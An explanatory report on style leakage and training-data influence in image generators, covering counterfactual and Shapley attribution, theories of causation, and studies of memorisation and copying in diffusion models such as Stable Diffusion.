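# Measuring how training artworks influence AI-generated images, and when a style has leaked

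## What people mean when they say a style has leaked

Text-to-image generators produce pictures from written descriptions. Developers train them on very large collections of images from the web, including work by living artists. When a generated picture looks like a particular painter's work, people often say that the painter's style has "leaked" into it.

People who say a style has leaked can mean different things. Some mean that the program reproduced an existing painting, or that it imitated a painter because a user typed the painter's name. Others mean that the painter's manner appeared when nobody had asked for it. Still others are making a causal claim, that the picture would have come out differently if the training data had never included the painter's work. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another, and much current litigation touches on the difference.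 Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current generators use diffusion or flow matching, a closely related method. *DNA* (2026), a paper on tracing generated images to the model that made them, describes these two methods as dominant. To train a diffusion model, developers take a picture with its caption, add random noise to the picture, and have a neural network estimate that noise. They then adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next estimate slightly more accurate. They repeat this over a very large number of pictures, at noise levels from a light speckle to pure static. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) explains that these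 models usually also have a text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers the network can use, and a second network, which compresses pictures before the noise removal and restores them to full size afterwards.

Captions matter a great deal for style because they can pair a painter's name with the painter's pictures, and the network can then learn to treat the name as a description of a look. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, searched the captions of 12 million images from LAION, a public collection of web pictures, for the names of artists, movements and media. After they discarded very common phrases, dead links and duplicates, 511,921 images still carried at least one of 3,840 such tags.

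To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise. The network, guided by the prompt, estimates the noise, and the program removes some of it. This cycle repeats (30 times in the experiments of Ferrara and colleagues). A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, note that the same prompt and seed will normally give the same picture, while a new seed can give a completely different one. They conclude that we should ask what fraction of a prompt's outputs has some property. A single image is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, though it may show what the model can produce.

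In theory, the training task rewards copying. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, write out the best possible guess at the clean picture behind a noisy image x, which is equivalent to this:

ŷ(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here the yᵢ are the training pictures and σ is the amount of noise. The guess is an average of the training pictures, weighted towards those nearest to x. Under heavy noise every picture counts about equally, so the guess is a blur of the whole collection. As the noise falls, the weight moves to the single nearest picture, so a perfect network could only output pictures from its training set. Real networks make errors, and in Kaiser and Kollmann's account those errors smooth out the pull towards individual pictures, which lets the networks produce new ones. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires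 rethinking (again) generalization*, note that researchers have proposed several explanations for why practical models produce new images but do not yet know how these fit together.

### Why a style is harder to pin down than a copy

One can show that a program copied a picture by comparing the output with the original, but a style belongs to a body of work and has no single original. Somepalli and colleagues define style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective, though they acknowledge that its precise definition is disputed. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements In the Era Of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, instead consider an artist to have a unique style if the artist's works are consistently recognisable as that artist's.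 Under either definition, one has to look at many works, and these may differ in style. *AI-Experiment* (2026), a project that adapted a generator to a single artist, treated different aspects of the artist's style separately because the work had varied over time.

Style also mixes with subject matter. Ferrara and colleagues generated pictures from 16,000 prompts pairing 80 everyday subjects with 50 artists and movements, then mapped which parts of each picture the subject word and the style word influenced. On average, the two words influenced largely separate regions, but there were exceptions. A picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, also showed a woman beside the carrot. A cow in the style of Rembrandt wore clothes, which were partly due to the style word.

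*Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Doh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for whole art movements. When only the style term in a prompt was changed, the setting and clothing changed along with the colour and texture. One observer might therefore see a harbour in a generated image as subject matter, while another sees it as part of a harbour painter's style.

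Artists also share styles. *StyleDecoupler* (2026) introduces a collection of 280,000 artworks by 1,556 artists under 152 style labels, or roughly ten artists per label. An output that looks Impressionist may resemble the work of dozens of painters, with nothing to single out one of them. The labels are also open to question. Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues report in *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations* that neural networks often group works in ways that depart from art history.

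Leitch and Chen (2025), in *Unlimited Editions*, object to treating style as purely visual. They argue that style is also the way an artist resolves a creative struggle, including the struggle with influences. If they are right, software that compares finished images can measure only the visible part of a style.

### Five claims and the evidence each one needs

In an invented example, a living painter makes harbour scenes in oils, with low grey light, boats cropped by the edge of the canvas, and a band of ochre along the quay. A generator's training collection includes 200 of these paintings, with her name in the captions.

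An artist who says that the model copied her work needs an output that matches a particular painting. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a work when one can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific work. A new arrangement of boats in her colours would not qualify. The copy must also appear often enough to rule out coincidence. On their account, memorisation happens during training, and a copy in the output is a symptom of it. A model may therefore have memorised one of her paintings even if no user has yet typed a prompt that produces a copy.

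Imitation on request is easier to show. Researchers can run the same prompts and seeds with and without the artist's name and check whether the artist's traits appear when the name is included. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available generator, for paintings in the style of 96 artists. They found strong resemblance for Georges Seurat and little for the digital artist Greg Rutkowski, whose work the developers had reportedly left out of the training data. A positive result shows that using the name produces the style, but not whether the style also appears when nobody types the name.

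That remaining possibility is unprompted style leakage, the sense in which the word "leak" fits best. To show it, prompts such as "a fishing harbour at dawn, oil painting", run with many seeds, would have to produce her recognisable traits more often than they appear in harbour paintings generally, since grey light and boats come with the subject. *The Silent Brush*, a conference paper, uses "style leakage" more broadly, for any style that reappears when the prompt mentions none, and proposes a test protocol called Art Arena to rank such styles. In papers on style transfer, the technique of rendering a scene in the manner of a reference picture, "leakage" means that the reference picture's own objects or layout intrude into the output. *CLeaR* (2026) and *SafeStyle* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aim to reduce this fault.

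To say that an image depends on her paintings is to say that it would have been different without them. Researchers call this counterfactual influence, and it has several formal definitions. The direct test is to retrain the model without the 200 paintings, use the same prompt and seed, and compare the two pictures. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces one such comparison from work by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT. It shows an image from a model trained on works by 744 artists next to the versions that result from excluding each artist in turn. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai and Gifford found that with large training sets one can often remove any single image, or everything by one artist, without changing the output.

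Cooper and Grimmelmann note that training twice on identical data with different random choices gives two different models, so part of any change seen in the removal test may have nothing to do with the missing paintings. A careful test either holds those choices fixed or measures their effect. The claim must also specify what the test removes. *Guda* (2026), a paper on the influence of whole groups of images, warns that the effect of removing a group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing its members. Removing all 200 paintings might make a large difference even if removing any one of them makes none.

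Finally, someone may say that the model has a general skill at making pictures that look like paintings. Models trained without her work, or even without any of the same pictures, would support this claim if they still produced much the same result. There is good evidence of this kind for faces. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes networks trained on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs. With large sets of up to 100,000 pictures, two networks that started from the same noise produced nearly identical faces.

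*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same agreement with only 2,048 photographs per model, but copies began to accumulate after a certain point in training. Photographs of faces also have a lot in common, and a distinctive way of painting a quay may not be as widely shared. The absence of copies does not show that general skill explains everything. Kaiser and Kollmann found that, with longer training and larger models, the partly finished pictures moved closer to the training images relative to comparable unseen ones, whether or not any final output was a copy.

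### Resemblance and dependence can come apart

An output's resemblance to an artist's work does not prove that it depends on that work, and much confusion comes from assuming it does. In the invented case, an output may or may not look like the painter's work, and either way it may or may not change if developers remove all 200 paintings and train the model again.

| | The output would change without her paintings | The output would stay essentially the same |
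|---|---|---|
| **The output resembles her work** | The prompt gives her name. Without her paintings the name has no look attached to it, and an ordinary harbour appears. | The prompt asks for a grey harbour in oils. Many painters of the same coast work in the same manner, and their pictures are enough to produce it. |
| **The output does not resemble her work** | The prompt asks for a photograph of a rare type of dredger. Only her paintings showed one, so the shape of the vessel changes. | The prompt asks for a bowl of lemons. Thousands of other pictures supply all that it needs. |

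The dredger is the least intuitive case. The model learned what a dredger looks like from her paintings, but the output shows it photographically, with none of her light or colour. A search for similar-looking images would miss her contribution.

The grey harbour case causes the most trouble in disputes, because the painter may sincerely recognise her own manner in a picture that didn't depend on her work. Her style overlaps with that of her neighbours, so the model could produce the same look without her paintings. They were therefore not necessary for this picture, though they may still have contributed during training.

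Dai and Gifford's experiments include real cases close to the upper two cells. Paul Melcher, an image-licensing consultant, describes them in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*. In one case, a model trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the training set was a work from the 1400s, thought to be by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the image substantially. In the other case, which used a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left the image essentially unchanged. These cases are stronger evidence about dependence than about resemblance, because the closest match in a collection may not be very close.

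Melcher also points out that deleting a file does not necessarily remove the work it shows, because a large collection may also hold reproductions, crops and descriptions of it. If the harbour painter's canvases also appear in exhibition photographs and on postcards without her name, removing the 200 captioned images leaves some of her work in the training data. An unchanged output would then show only that those 200 files were not needed to produce it.

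## Defining influence by what would change without a work

Researchers have defined counterfactual influence in several ways. The definitions differ in how they treat a work that other works could replace, so they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same painter's influence.

### Leave-one-out influence

Let T be the full training set and u one unit in it, such as a single image or everything by one artist. Choose a number that describes the outcome of interest, for instance a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly an output shows a certain manner. Write v(S) for the average of that number over models trained on a set S. The leave-one-out influence of u is then:

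I(u) = v(T) − v(T without u)

If the average score is 0.9 with the harbour painter's works and 0.6 without them, her influence is 0.3. A negative result would mean that the score rises without her works.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, traces leave-one-out testing to work by Cook in 1977, before modern neural networks. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, point out that the value such a test gives a piece of data depends on the training method, the measure of performance and the rest of the training set, so it is not a fixed property of the data.

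The formula uses averages because training involves chance. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied programs that assign labels to images. They define a training example's influence on a given image as the probability that a model labels the image correctly after training on everything, minus the same probability after training without that example. They estimated that measuring these probabilities for every example in a set of 50,000 training images, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs.

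They avoided most of this computation by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Each image is then in the training data of some models but not others, so the same models can be used to measure every image's influence. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models. The result is the average effect of adding an image to a random part of the collection. This only approximates leave-one-out influence, because that part may lack the images that would otherwise have taken the added image's place.

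### Counterfactual memorisation

One can also ask how much a training example affects the model's performance on that same example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman and Zhang's measure of this to text:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of words or word fragments that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They rejected the simpler method of training two models that differ in one document, because chance differences between training runs would outweigh that document's effect. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates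 the definition. For an image generator, a natural equivalent of accuracy would be how well the model removes noise from x.

A model may be able to copy a work that has a low counterfactual memorisation score, and duplicates show this most clearly. Among about two million news articles, Zhang and colleagues found some 38,000 with at least one near-duplicate. Those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), since a model trained without one version had probably seen another. A formulaic article about stock options scored about 0.04, while an unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Yet studies that look for copied passages in generated text find that repetition makes copying more likely. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found both effects in one small language model, where near-duplicates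 sharply lowered the scores of texts that could still be extracted almost word for word. By the same logic, a generator could produce a near-copy of a painting that appears on a thousand posters, even if the painting's memorisation score is close to zero.

A high score doesn't imply a copy either. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, even though their programs output only labels and so could not reproduce a photograph.

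The same comparison can measure a training example's influence on something else, such as an unseen image or a generated text. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially improved the model's accuracy on a particular test image. These pairs included 1,462 different test images, about 3% of the total, and 1,298 of those test images were paired with only one training image. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that for most unseen news articles, every training article had an influence close to zero. They explain that in templated articles, many similar training examples share the influence.

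### Removing groups and dividing the credit

Group removal uses the same formula with a set of units G in place of u: v(T) − v(T without G). An invented example with four painters shows how much the result can differ from the sum of the leave-one-out influences.

Painters A, B and C share a style. One output scores 0.9 for that style if the training set includes any of the three and 0.1 if it includes none. Painter D has a distinct style, and a different output scores 0.9 for it if the training set includes D and 0.1 otherwise.

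| Painters removed | Fall in the score for the shared manner | Fall in the score for D's manner |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (or B, or C) | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C together | 0.8 | 0 |
| D alone | 0 | 0.8 |

A, B and C each have a leave-one-out influence of zero, while D's is 0.8, even though one output shows the style A, B and C share as strongly as the other shows D's. D scores higher because nobody else paints like D. If B and C withdrew their work, A's influence would rise from zero to 0.8 without any change in A's paintings.

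The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, handles this case differently. Imagine starting with an empty training set and adding the painters in a random order, training a new model each time. Each painter gets credit for the change in score on arrival, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For n units it equals:

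φ(u) = (1/n) Σ [v(S with u) − v(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other units, and |S| is the number of units in S. In the example, whichever of A, B and C arrives first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other two add nothing. Each is first in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. D gets nothing for this output and 0.8 for the other one. Across both outputs, the Shapley shares add up to 1.6, which is the total fall in the scores if all four painters leave, while the leave-one-out influences add up to half of that.

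Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value with three conditions. A unit that doesn't change the score of any set it is added to should get a value of zero. Two units that always make the same difference to the score should get equal values. When the overall score is a sum of separate scores, a unit's value should be the sum of its values for each. They show that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiplier, satisfies all three. This uniqueness is part of the method's appeal. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes rapid growth in the method's use since 2019.

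Ghorbani and Zou used both the Shapley value and leave-one-out to look for mislabelled examples in three data sets. The Shapley value found them early in every case, while leave-one-out did little better than random inspection on two of the three models. This is some practical evidence for using the Shapley value to find bad data, but it doesn't show whether equal shares are fair to painters with similar styles. The mathematics can help answer that question only if one accepts the three conditions.

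Exact Shapley values would also take far too much computation for a real generator. A collection of 744 artists has 2⁷⁴⁴ possible subsets, a number with more than 220 digits, and each would need its own trained model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the data and stop adding data once the score is close to that of the full set.

Averaging over random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, produces a different value again. If each painter had a 70% chance of inclusion, B and C would both be missing 9% of the time, and A's average influence would be about 0.07. With a 50% chance, it would be 0.2. The underlying facts are the same each time, so a reported influence means little unless the reader knows how much of the other painters' work was present.

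### When several causes are each enough

Philosophers call the situation of A, B and C overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each alone would have been enough to bring about the effect. It has been a problem for theories of causation that rely on what would have happened otherwise.

The best known of these theories is from *Causation*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1973). It says that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis holds that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary for it. An event can cause another through a chain of intermediate steps, each dependent on the one before, even if a backup would have produced the same final result.

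Lewis developed this account for preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. He set aside cases in which the causes have an equal claim, saying that he had no firm intuitions about them. Under his 1973 account, the absence of dependence is therefore not enough to rule out A, B and C as causes of the output, but the account does not establish that all three are causes.

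Later philosophers tried to fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, since revised) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suppose both rocks hit it at the same moment and either would have broken it. Christopher Hitchcock's solution is to ask what Suzy's throw would have done if Billy had not thrown. Then the bottle breaks only if she throws, so her throw counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to Billy's. For the painters, this means removing B and C from the training set before testing A's influence. The Shapley calculation includes that comparison, along with others in which B or C is present.

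Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, assign degrees of responsibility. In their example, a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 election victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) puts each winning voter's degree at 1/6 in the 11–0 case and 1 in the 6–5 case. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before the voter's own became decisive, which is five at 11–0. Painter A, who becomes decisive once B and C are gone, has a degree of 1/3, and D has a degree of 1 for the output in D's manner. Because all six winning voters in a 6–5 election have a degree of 1, the degrees are not shares of a total and are a poor basis for dividing a payment.

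A different version of the rock-throwing story shows a weakness in the Shapley value. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. Most people would say that only Suzy broke it. But either throw alone would have been enough, so a Shapley calculation based on who threw gives each of them half the credit. It uses only the final result for each combination of throwers and ignores how that result came about. Similarly, a model might have learned the shared manner entirely from A's paintings, with B's and C's as unused backups, and the table above would be the same. Detecting this would require studying the training process itself.

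Philosophers have workable answers to the problem of A, B and C, but they have not agreed on one or settled on a theory that handles every case. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even in sophisticated counterfactual accounts, the strategy that solves overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers in other cases, such as double prevention, in which one event stops another that would have stopped the outcome.

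### Does it follow that nobody influenced the output?

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, call an output unattributable if no single unit exists whose omission would have led to a different output. Under this definition, the output in the shared manner is unattributable to any of the four painters. It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

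1. Removing any one painter would leave the output unchanged.
2. A painter influenced the output only if removing that painter alone would have changed it.
3. So no painter influenced the output.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true in the example, but the second is false on any ordinary understanding of influence. By the same reasoning, no voter in an 11–0 election contributed to the winner's victory. The second premise also leaves the 0.8 fall unexplained. The style disappears when the works of A, B and C are removed together, and the group contains only those three painters' work.

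Some philosophers identify causation with dependence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2021 paper in which Robert Northcott holds that preemption is no obstacle to doing so. One could likewise make the second premise true by defining "influence" as leave-one-out influence, but the conclusion would then only restate the first premise. It would give no reason to think that the model learned nothing from A, or that it could have produced the manner without any of the three.

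Dai and Gifford make a narrower claim than the argument above. They write that a small change, no matter which unit is removed, indicates causal independence from any single unit, and they cite Lewis's 1973 paper. This is correct if "independence" means a lack of dependence in Lewis's sense. They also state that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups.

A large effect from removing a group of works shows that something in the group mattered, but further tests are needed to find out what. Removing A, B and C lowers the score by 0.8, and removing A, B, C and D lowers it by the same amount. The second result doesn't make D an influence on the shared manner.

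### Changing the outcome or the unit

So far the outcome has been a style score, but it could instead be the exact pixels of the image. Removing A might move a boat slightly to the left without changing the style. A would then have some influence on the pixels but none on the style score.

A pixel-by-pixel test could count almost any training picture as an influence, since each might alter some pixel somewhere. Philosophers have met a similar problem with causes. In the rock-throwing case, Suzy's throw makes a difference if a bottle that shatters a moment later counts as a different event. Lewis resisted this solution because it produces too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would become a cause of death, since it affected the timing. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, nevertheless moved towards a theory based on whether, when and how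 one event affects another, and critics raised the dinner example against it.

Dai and Gifford address this by measuring how large the change is. They use the distance between pixel values and a "semantic" distance, which compares numerical summaries of the images from a separate neural network. They add the second measure because pixel distance alone can mislead. For example, shifting an entire harbour scene sideways changes many pixels but leaves its style the same. Neither distance measures a particular artist's style, so a small change in either is only indirect evidence that the style survived.

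A third option is to measure how much removing A changes the probability of getting the shared manner. Suppose that a prompt produces the manner for 30 out of 100 seeds when all three painters are in the training set, and for 20 out of 100 when A is missing. A's influence on the probability is then 10 percentage points. A may still have no influence on a particular picture, because the output for that seed may still score 0.9 without A. Lewis made a similar change to his theory to allow for chance, so that an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less probable without it. An artist who worries about how often a generator imitates her would want the probability, while a dispute over one published image might depend on the result for that image's seed.

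The choice of unit matters just as much. D, like the harbour painter with her 200 pictures, may be irreplaceable as an artist even though D's other works could replace any single canvas. Ghorbani and Zou allow a unit to be a whole source of data, and in one experiment they valued 22 health centres instead of individual patients.

Shapley shares also depend on how the same training images are divided into units. If A and B form a studio and count as one unit, the studio and C get 0.4 each, so C gains and A and B's combined share drops from about 0.53 to 0.4. If A instead registers two halves of a portfolio as separate units, and each half is enough to teach the manner, the four units get 0.2 each. A's total then rises from about 0.27 to 0.4, while B and C each drop to 0.2.

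Dai and Gifford observe that, at the extreme, one could treat the entire training set as a single unit and attribute every output to it, which would be correct but useless. They suspect that single removals have little effect because many parts of a large collection carry the same information, and they leave open whether some grouping larger than one artist would avoid the problem. In the example, A, B and C form such a group, but identifying it requires already knowing which painters can replace each other.

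## Evidence from copied images

Measuring influence by removing artworks from the training data requires training a generator more than once, which few people can afford for a large model. Searching for copies requires only one trained model and its training images.

### How researchers search for copies

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which later papers usually cite under Nicholas Carlini's name, call a training image extractable if a procedure that doesn't start from the image can get the model to output something very close to it. For two images a and b with d pixel values between 0 and 1, their distance is:

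ℓ(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

They counted an output as a copy if this distance was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They did not count a generated portrait of Barack Obama as a copy, although he was easily recognisable, because its distance from every training image was above 0.3.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the generator, on the captions of its 350,000 most-duplicated training images. The researchers generated 500 pictures per caption, each with a different seed, for a total of 175 million. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were almost identical. Plain grey backgrounds made some unrelated pictures seem similar, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the distance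 between the two pictures' worst-matching tiles. They then compared the candidates with the training images. They found 94 copies using a distance threshold, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Most were photographs of people, products for sale, or logos and posters. Other art and graphics made up at most 11%.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a broader definition, counting an output as replicating a training image if both contained the same object, with at most minor changes, in the foreground or background. They gave the same version of Stable Diffusion 9,000 random captions from LAION and used copy-detection software to find each output's closest match among 12 million training images. About 170 outputs (1.88%) had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these contained copied material.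 For example, prompts with the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced a particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time.

These two rates measure different things. Somepalli and colleagues would count a copied sofa in a new room as a copy, but a test that compares whole pictures would probably miss it. They also searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so their rate is probably too low even by their own definition. The other search used the captions most likely to produce copies, so its rate would probably be lower for ordinary prompts.

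A fixed threshold can also produce false matches. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs, Nasr and colleagues found that nearly all the pairs of outputs and training images within a distance of 0.05 were just blue skies or green landscapes. They instead checked whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with the next closest ones.

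Majhi and Bagchi (2026) point out in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that an output tends to resemble the training image whose caption prompted it, simply because the caption describes both. When they tested whether outputs were closer to that image than to random ones, they got 596 false alarms from 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. To correct for this, they put unmemorised images through the same procedure to measure how much resemblance captions produce on their own. They applied the corrected test to 61 images that earlier researchers had verified as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4. At an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, it confirmed 36 of them when it used each image's typical output and about 46 when it used the closest output. This suggests that the model copies some memorised images only occasionally.

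### What makes a model copy

Duplication of training images is the best-supported cause of copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but this result is biased because they deliberately searched among duplicated images. The other study avoided much of that bias by using random captions. It found that the training images behind the closest matches appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image.

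Removing duplicates reduces copying, but by very different amounts. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 images from CIFAR-10 as duplicates and trained a new model, and the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect in web-scale collections, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and copying. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, later reported such an effect. In a comparison of small test models, removing near-duplicates as well as exact ones cut potentially memorised images fivefold. The comparison counted prompts that kept producing the same picture, so it did not confirm that the images were memorised.

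A model can also copy an image that appears only once in its training data. Google's Imagen did so for 3 of 500 unusual images, while the same method found no copies among 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set. Duplication matters only when some images appear much more often than others. According to Somepalli and colleagues, if every image appeared 1,000 times, the resulting model should be the same as if each appeared once, given the same amount of training.

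The text encoder can make copying worse. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, explain that Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts to a fixed length by repeating an end-of-text marker. The encoder stores its summary of the whole prompt at that marker, so a short prompt gives the network dozens of near-identical summaries. When they replaced or partly hid the repeated markers, copying fell sharply without a loss of image quality. Exact copying also largely disappeared in version 2.1, which no longer repeats the marker, but this is weaker evidence because the two versions also differ in other ways.

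Famous artworks are the most exposed to copying because they are duplicated so often. Somepalli and colleagues generated recognisable versions of *The Scream* and Hokusai's *Great Wave*, which have been reproduced many times online. A little-known harbour painter with one photograph of each canvas faces a much lower risk. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) cites a warning that removing duplicates may also erase meaningful cultural associations.

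### Copying in newer models

Newer models seem to copy whole images less often, but they still reproduce parts of them. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports extracting training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Webster describes "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training image but vary some part of it. For example, sellers often show many printed designs on the same product photograph, and removing duplicates may leave all of these versions in the data.

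Majhi and Bagchi show that a test can easily miss copying. They first checked whether Stable Diffusion 2's outputs copied the specific image linked to each prompt, and confirmed no copies. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image on their list of candidates. When they treated each shared layout as the unit, the test flagged 189 of 197 prompts. They caution that this last result depends on an assumption that their comparison prompts may not satisfy.

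Researchers disagree about whether memorisation has increased in later models. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports that later versions of Stable Diffusion raise more concern about memorisation and that version 2 had the highest level of any model tested. This appears to contradict the finding that exact copying largely disappeared in version 2.1. But *MMDT* also found that models memorised concepts more strongly than pixels, so a model could produce fewer exact copies while still reproducing layouts, logos and watermarks, such as the "Getty Images" mark that six openly available models produced.

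There is little evidence about the most recent generators. Kim and No wrote that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. Closed systems are even harder to study because most extraction methods rely on information such as training captions or the training set itself, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

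### Why most outputs are not copies

Although a perfect network could only output training images, real networks copy far less as the training set grows. Majhi and Bagchi trained small models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images for 100,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the network's parameters, and checked 500 outputs from each:

| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
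| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

For the two largest sets, they compared the outputs with only 2,000 of the training images. When they trained a model on 1,000 images for three times as long, it produced 24 copies, so copying doesn't depend only on the number of training images.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a larger training set leaves a longer gap between when a model starts making good pictures and when it starts making copies. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. In their main experiments, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs they used. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and about 3 million with 10,000.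 A developer who stops training after quality levels off but before copies appear gets good pictures without copies.

Networks start producing copies later in training when the collection is larger, and not only because they see each picture less often. When Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture in every step, the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the collection. Their explanation is that networks tend to learn smooth, general patterns first. The function that would reproduce every training picture exactly is much more irregular, especially for a large collection, so the network takes longer to fit it. Beyond a certain number of pictures, which depends on the network, it cannot fit that function at all, however long it trains.

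Their largest network had only 16 million parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* reports a similar pattern in a full-size generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the model was trained further on subsets of a 10,000-image collection, the point at which memorisation began was again proportional to the number of images. This suggests that the harbour painter's risk is greatest when someone trains a generator further on her 200 canvases alone. That is much closer to the conditions that produce copies than training on a web-scale collection, where her canvases are a tiny part of the data.

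### Pictures assembled from patches

The timing of copies doesn't explain where new pictures come from. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, offer an answer for one type of network. These networks have two limitations: each pixel's update depends only on nearby pixels, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. The best possible guess under these limits resembles the earlier formula for a perfect network, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures. In the same notation, the guess for pixel k is:

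ŷₖ = Σₚ wₚ cₚ / Σₚ wₚ, where wₚ = exp(−‖xₖ − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here p runs over every patch of every training picture, cₚ is the colour at the centre of that patch, and xₖ is the patch of the noisy picture around pixel k. As the noise falls, each pixel's colour approaches the one at the centre of its single best-matching patch. Neighbouring areas can take their colours from different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

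Their simplest example has two training pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect network could output only those two. A network limited to three-by-three-pixel patches can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and comparing the resulting pictures. On four collections of small images, their best models had a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement. The formula also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which arise because distant parts of the picture form independently. For a network with attention, a mechanism that connects distant parts of an image, the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises, tested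 on the same pictures. The theory therefore only partly explains networks with attention, and it doesn't cover text prompts.

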